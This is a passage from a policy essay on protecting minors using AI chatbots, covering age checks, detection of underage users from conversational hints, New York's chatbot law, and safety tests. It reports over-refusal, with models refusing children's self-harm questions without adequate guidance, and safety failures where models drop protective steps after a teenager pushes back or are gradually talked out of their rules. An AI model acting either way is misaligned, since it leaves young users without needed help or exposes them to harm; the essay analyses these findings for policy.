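The overall failure rates overstate the risk in a single chat, because Mock and colleagues tested several versions of each situation and counted a failure if it occurred in any version. The grader agreed with most of the clinicians on 91% of the points they reviewed, but many of those points concerned whether a criterion applied. Agreement on the quality of replies was weaker. The chatbots ran without the filters and instructions that companies add to their consumer products.

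The chatbots failed more often when the teenager pushed back on a refusal. On mental health diagnosis, the failure rate rose by 11.8 percentage points without the prompt and by 9.9 points with it. For medication advice, the increases were 9.7 and 7.7 points. Including the user's age in the prompt lowered the initial failure rate but only slightly reduced the effect of pushback. The prompt made a larger difference when the teenager turned down outside help, such as a suggestion to tell a parent. Turning down help raised the failure rate on emotional dependence by 17.6 points without the prompt and by only 1.6 points with it.

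The reasoning that some models write before they answer partly explains the failures. When the reasoning didn't mention the risk, 66% of replies failed. When it mentioned the risk but left out some of the necessary steps, 58% failed. When it mentioned the risk and included all the necessary steps, 14% failed. In a few cases, the reasoning mentioned the risk but the model deliberately skipped a step, almost always because the teenager had said no to it.

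Younger children's chats show a similar pattern. Arif, Borah and Mihalcea (2026), in *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI*, had a language model play a child aged 7 to 11 over five questions and scored the answers of 13 models from 1 to 5. On single questions, stating the child's age raised the average score by about 1.7 points compared with giving no hint. In the five-question chats, scores fell at about the same rate whether or not the model was told the age. The decline was steepest in the smaller and older models, and came mainly from stock refusals and less emotional support, not from more harmful content. In a benchmark of Chinese models, *Raising the Bar for Chinese Adolescent LLM Safety* (2026), the model that scored best on longer dialogues still scored below zero on six of the ten that involved relational pressure.

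Five questions or 20 exchanges is short compared with months of daily use. OpenAI said in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that its safeguards worked better in short exchanges and that parts of the safety training could degrade as a conversation grew. For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline at first but, many messages later, give an answer that broke its own rules. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (2026), a primer for people working in the field, describes how a user can gradually talk a model out of its rules, sometimes over several sessions.

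OpenAI's models now write short notes about earlier signs of serious danger, keep them for a limited time and consult them in later chats. According to OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), the company's updates improved safe responses in long test conversations by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. OpenAI gave no starting rates, so the remaining failure rate is unknown. A 50% improvement could mean a rise in safe responses from 60% to 90% or from 20% to 30%.

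New York's chatbot law may restrict these notes. It lists using information about a user's mental health from a previous session as an "unsafe" feature, and the text published by the New York State Senate contains no exception for safety. Read literally, the law would let ChatGPT use last week's suicidal message from a verified adult but not from a 15-year-old. Legislators presumably wanted to stop chatbots from using intimate memories to build attachment, a risk that *AI and Suicide Prevention* also describes. The Attorney General could settle this in rules.

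### When a user classed as an adult mentions being 13

Suppose a user passes an age check and weeks later mentions in an unrelated chat that she is 13. In New York, if this gives the provider actual knowledge that she is a minor, offering her the restricted features becomes unlawful even though she passed the check.

The chatbot law doesn't define actual knowledge, but the state's proposed social media rules did. According to Mondaq, their definition included a minor's own statement of age if the platform could reasonably associate it with a particular user. A message typed into a logged-in account seems to fit. EPIC noted that under the proposed rules, data a platform already held could show that someone was a minor but never that they were an adult. The chatbot law's interim test treats a user's own word the same way. This is sensible because adults have little to gain by claiming to be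 13 and lose only some features if the provider believes them.

The chatbot law gives no grace period, and the next reply may come within seconds. The language model has just read the message, so it is better able to stop an erotic roleplay immediately than a separate age model that updates later. Another New York law, on children's data, gives operators 30 days to delete a user's data after learning that the user is a minor, with exceptions for strictly necessary processing and informed consent, according to Inside Privacy's *New York Begins Rulemaking for Two Children’s Data Privacy Laws*. A chatbot's data could include months of conversations, some of which the teenager may want to keep.

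A user's plain statement of age surely meets the "reason to believe" test that Fox Rothschild finds in most U.S. companion chatbot laws. It would also count under Colorado's draft rules and in China, but in California it probably wouldn't override a phone's signal that the user is an adult.

Federal privacy law would not protect this user, because it covers only children aged 12 and under. If she had written that she was 12, the provider would be in a weak position. Transformer's *Child safety vs privacy* explains that services have been able to rely on users ticking a box to confirm their age. A company that accepts a user's word at sign-up can hardly dismiss it when she later gives a lower age.

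A statement that suggests the user is a minor deserves less weight if the user may be writing a story, quoting a daughter or remembering school. If the user has already shown an adult's passport, "I'm 13" is weak evidence about the passport owner's age but good evidence that somebody else is using the account. In either case the provider can turn on the protections first and ask for confirmation afterwards. An adult would lose a few minutes, while waiting for proof could leave a child in the adult version indefinitely.

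### How much should a hint count?

Most users never state their age, so a provider that reassesses users must rely on hints. In the million-user example, the check passes 10,000 minors and 855,000 adults, so about 1.2% of the users classed as adults are minors. Suppose that 40% of those minors, but only 2% of the adults, ask for help with a ninth-grade maths worksheet, and that the same percentages ask about a novel that ninth-graders read in class. A given minor is then 20 times as likely as a given adult to make either request.

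| Users classed as adults | Minors | Adults | Chance that the user is a minor |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10,000 | 855,000 | 1.2% |
| Ask about the worksheet | 4,000 | 17,100 | 19% |
| Ask about both, if the hints are independent | 1,600 | 342 | 82% |
| Ask about both, if the hints are linked | 2,400 | 5,130 | 32% |

About four in five users who give one such hint are adults, because adults heavily outnumber minors overall. A second hint of the same strength raises the probability that the user is a minor to 82%, but only if the hints are independent, meaning that adults who ask about the worksheet are no more likely than other adults to ask about the novel.

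In real conversations, hints about a user's age are seldom independent. An adult who asks about a ninth-grade worksheet is often a parent or teacher, who will probably ask about the novel too. The last row assumes that 30% of the adults who ask about the worksheet also ask about the novel, compared with 60% of the minors. The second hint is then only twice as likely from a minor, and the probability that the user is a minor rises to 32%. Software that treated the hints as independent would put it at 82%, even though most of these users are adults. A different kind of evidence would help more, such as a user mentioning that they have to ask permission to go out on a school night.

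Even when users say they are under 18, some doubt remains. If 3,000 of the 10,000 minors eventually write that they are under 18, and one adult in a thousand writes something that looks the same, 22% of the users flagged are adults.

The threshold should depend on what the provider does next. If it acts on the worksheet alone, it reaches 4,000 minors and inconveniences 17,100 adults. If it waits for both hints, it inconveniences far fewer adults but misses most of the minors. A 19% chance that a user is a minor may justify turning on gentler replies, but it does not justify closing the account.

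Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Minor Detection from Multi-Turn Dialogue in High-Risk AI Interactions*, tested how well software can combine such hints. They generated 8,328 Chinese dialogues and tested their system on 1,665 in which no user stated an age or school stage. The adults in the test were deliberately hard to tell from teenagers; some were university students or were preparing for professional exams. The software had to tie each hint to the person speaking, so a mention of a daughter's homework didn't count as evidence that the speaker was at school.

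The software found 90% of the minors and wrongly flagged about 6% of the adults. A flag was therefore about 15 times likelier for a minor than for an adult, making it weaker evidence than the single hint in the example. If the software were as accurate on the million-user chatbot, it would find about 9,000 of the 10,000 minors but also flag about 53,000 adults, so only 15% of those flagged would be minors. Real adults may be easier to recognise than those in the test, and real minors who hide their age may be harder.

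People are not a reliable backup for the software. Fifty adults judged 40 of the dialogues, a set chosen to include many difficult ones, and were right 73% of the time on average. Zhang and colleagues advise against using the software's result alone for serious automated decisions, and recommend human review and a way to appeal.

### Does reassessment mean constant monitoring?

Reassessment means that software examines private conversations for signs of age. Chatbots hold large amounts of highly sensitive data, as NYU Stern points out, and teenagers may confide more than adults do. Ambrose (2026) notes in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* that many young people use chatbots to talk privately about sexual identity, health or relationships. Ambrose opposes a Senate bill that would collect logs of children's conversations, partly because some parents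 do not have their children's interests at heart.

A provider can reply that it must process every message anyway to answer it. Winecoff and Cooper define behavioural signals as data that a company already collects while offering its service. Some monitoring may also be unavoidable because California requires companion chatbots to detect suicidal messages, which ZwillGen suggests may require checking prompts and replies in real time.

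That reply is incomplete, because a company can answer a homework question without recording that the user is probably 14, and a stored guess can leak or end up in advertising. A provider can reduce the intrusion by using the result only to turn on protections, as discussed for Europe, and by estimating age less often. Zhang and colleagues trained a separate step to decide whether there was reason to consider the user's age, and a single school-related word or emotional remark was not enough.

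Protecting everyone by default avoids most of the problem, because the provider needs evidence of age only from people who ask to lift the protections.

### Would teenagers lose useful help?

Nearly one in five teenagers and young adults in the United States use AI for mental health advice, according to research that Mock and colleagues cite. Ambrose writes that more than 122 million Americans live with a shortage of mental health professionals. Barring minors from chatbots would remove this help along with the risks, and Techdirt's *Don't Ban Kids From Using Chatbots* argues that it would also violate the First Amendment.

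Supporters of New York's law reply that it restricts chatbot features, not minors' access to chatbots. Common Sense Media's *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026), a fact sheet supporting the bill, describes it as stopping chatbots from simulating companionship with minors. A 15-year-old can still ask about chemistry or anxiety.

The reply holds only if the restricted version is still helpful. A provider that fears penalties may prefer a refusal to a careful answer, and refusals can fail children. When Arif and colleagues put children's questions about self-harm to 13 models without saying that a child was asking, 84% of the replies were refusals without adequate guidance. Regulators who test only for harmful content would miss these failures. Mock and colleagues count a missed chance to help as a failure, which makes their test a better model for regulators.

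Minors may also switch to other services. After Louisiana and other states required age checks for pornography, some users hid their location and others moved to sites that ignored the law. Tech Policy Press warns that restrictions on chatbots could similarly push children towards foreign providers, or towards open models that run on their own computers with few safeguards. Nobody appears to have measured this for chatbots. Fewer teenagers would probably leave over the lack of a virtual girlfriend than over losing the whole assistant, so the warning is a stronger argument against bans than against protections inside the service.

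### Could a flag set by parents replace the check?

In a report for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a US think tank, Ambrose argues against requiring age checks for all chatbot users. The least intrusive checks are easy to cheat, Ambrose writes, while document checks are intrusive and exclude adults without ID. It is also hard to say which conversations need a check, because reasonable people may disagree about whether a conversation about sexual orientation is sexual, or whether one about a historical massacre is violent. Age checks also take the decision away from parents, who know how mature their child is.

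Ambrose favours age estimation over document checks, calling it better for privacy and citing a 99.3% success rate for Yoti's software with 13- to 17-year-olds. NIST's results for Yoti are less favourable, especially for girls, but they still weaken the objection that a check must be either easy to cheat or highly intrusive.

ITIF's alternative is a "child flag" that parents can choose to set on a device. Apps and websites with age-restricted content would have to check for the flag and block that content on flagged devices. Adults would not have to hand over any information, and they would be mistaken for minors only if they used a child's device. California's age signal is similar, except that the device must ask for an age during setup, while the flag is optional.

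The flag's weakness is that any child whose parents don't set it counts as an adult, so the children of inattentive parents would be the least protected. In the million-user example, parents would have to flag more than nine in ten minors before the flag protected more of them than a check with 10% false acceptance. The flag also depends on someone deciding what counts as age-restricted content, so it has the same problem with labels that Ambrose raises against age checks, and the absence of a content library makes that problem worse.

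Parts of ITIF's case do not depend on age. Ambrose supports rules that make chatbots refer any user with suicidal thoughts to crisis services. Such a rule protects a 15-year-old equally well whether or not the provider mistakes them for an adult.

### Should adults start with the minor's version?

Applying protections for minors to everyone would restrict adults who have done nothing to warrant it. The Business Council of New York State complained that the state's bill would make all adults pass an age check before using standard AI functions. Many adults also like what the rules restrict. Ambrose cites a study in *Science* that found people prefer flattering models even when the models give bad advice.

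EPIC replies, writing about social media, that adults lose nothing permanently because they can unlock the restricted features by proving their age. It also argues that the constitutional case against such laws is weaker because everything else remains openly accessible.

Whether this works for a chatbot depends on how many adults want the restrictions lifted. If a tenth of the 900,000 adults in the example do, 90,000 have to show their face or a document. If four fifths do, 720,000 have to, and the default is hardly different from checking everyone before they can use the chatbot. New York's list makes the higher figure more plausible, since it covers opinions, flattery and memory of personal matters, which most regular users would notice losing.

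A narrower default would restrict adults much less. Few would object if a chatbot never encouraged suicide, secrecy or an eating disorder, and those protections need no age check. *Common Chatbot Provisions*, by Gluck and Fryc (2026) of the Future of Privacy Forum, lists content safeguards and age-based access controls as separate kinds of rule, so a legislature can adopt either without the other. The tests by Mock and colleagues suggest that providers could do a good deal to protect all users. With no added instructions and no information about age, GPT-6.1 Sol failed 14% of the time, well below the 25% average for chatbots whose input showed that the user was a teenager.

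Many adults want romance, simulated friendship and long-term personal memory, and restricting these features mainly benefits minors. A provider can therefore put them behind an age check and reassess the users who pass. Some rules, such as California's default limit of two hours a day or advice to talk to a parent, make sense only for minors, and a provider can't apply them sensibly without some idea of the user's age.
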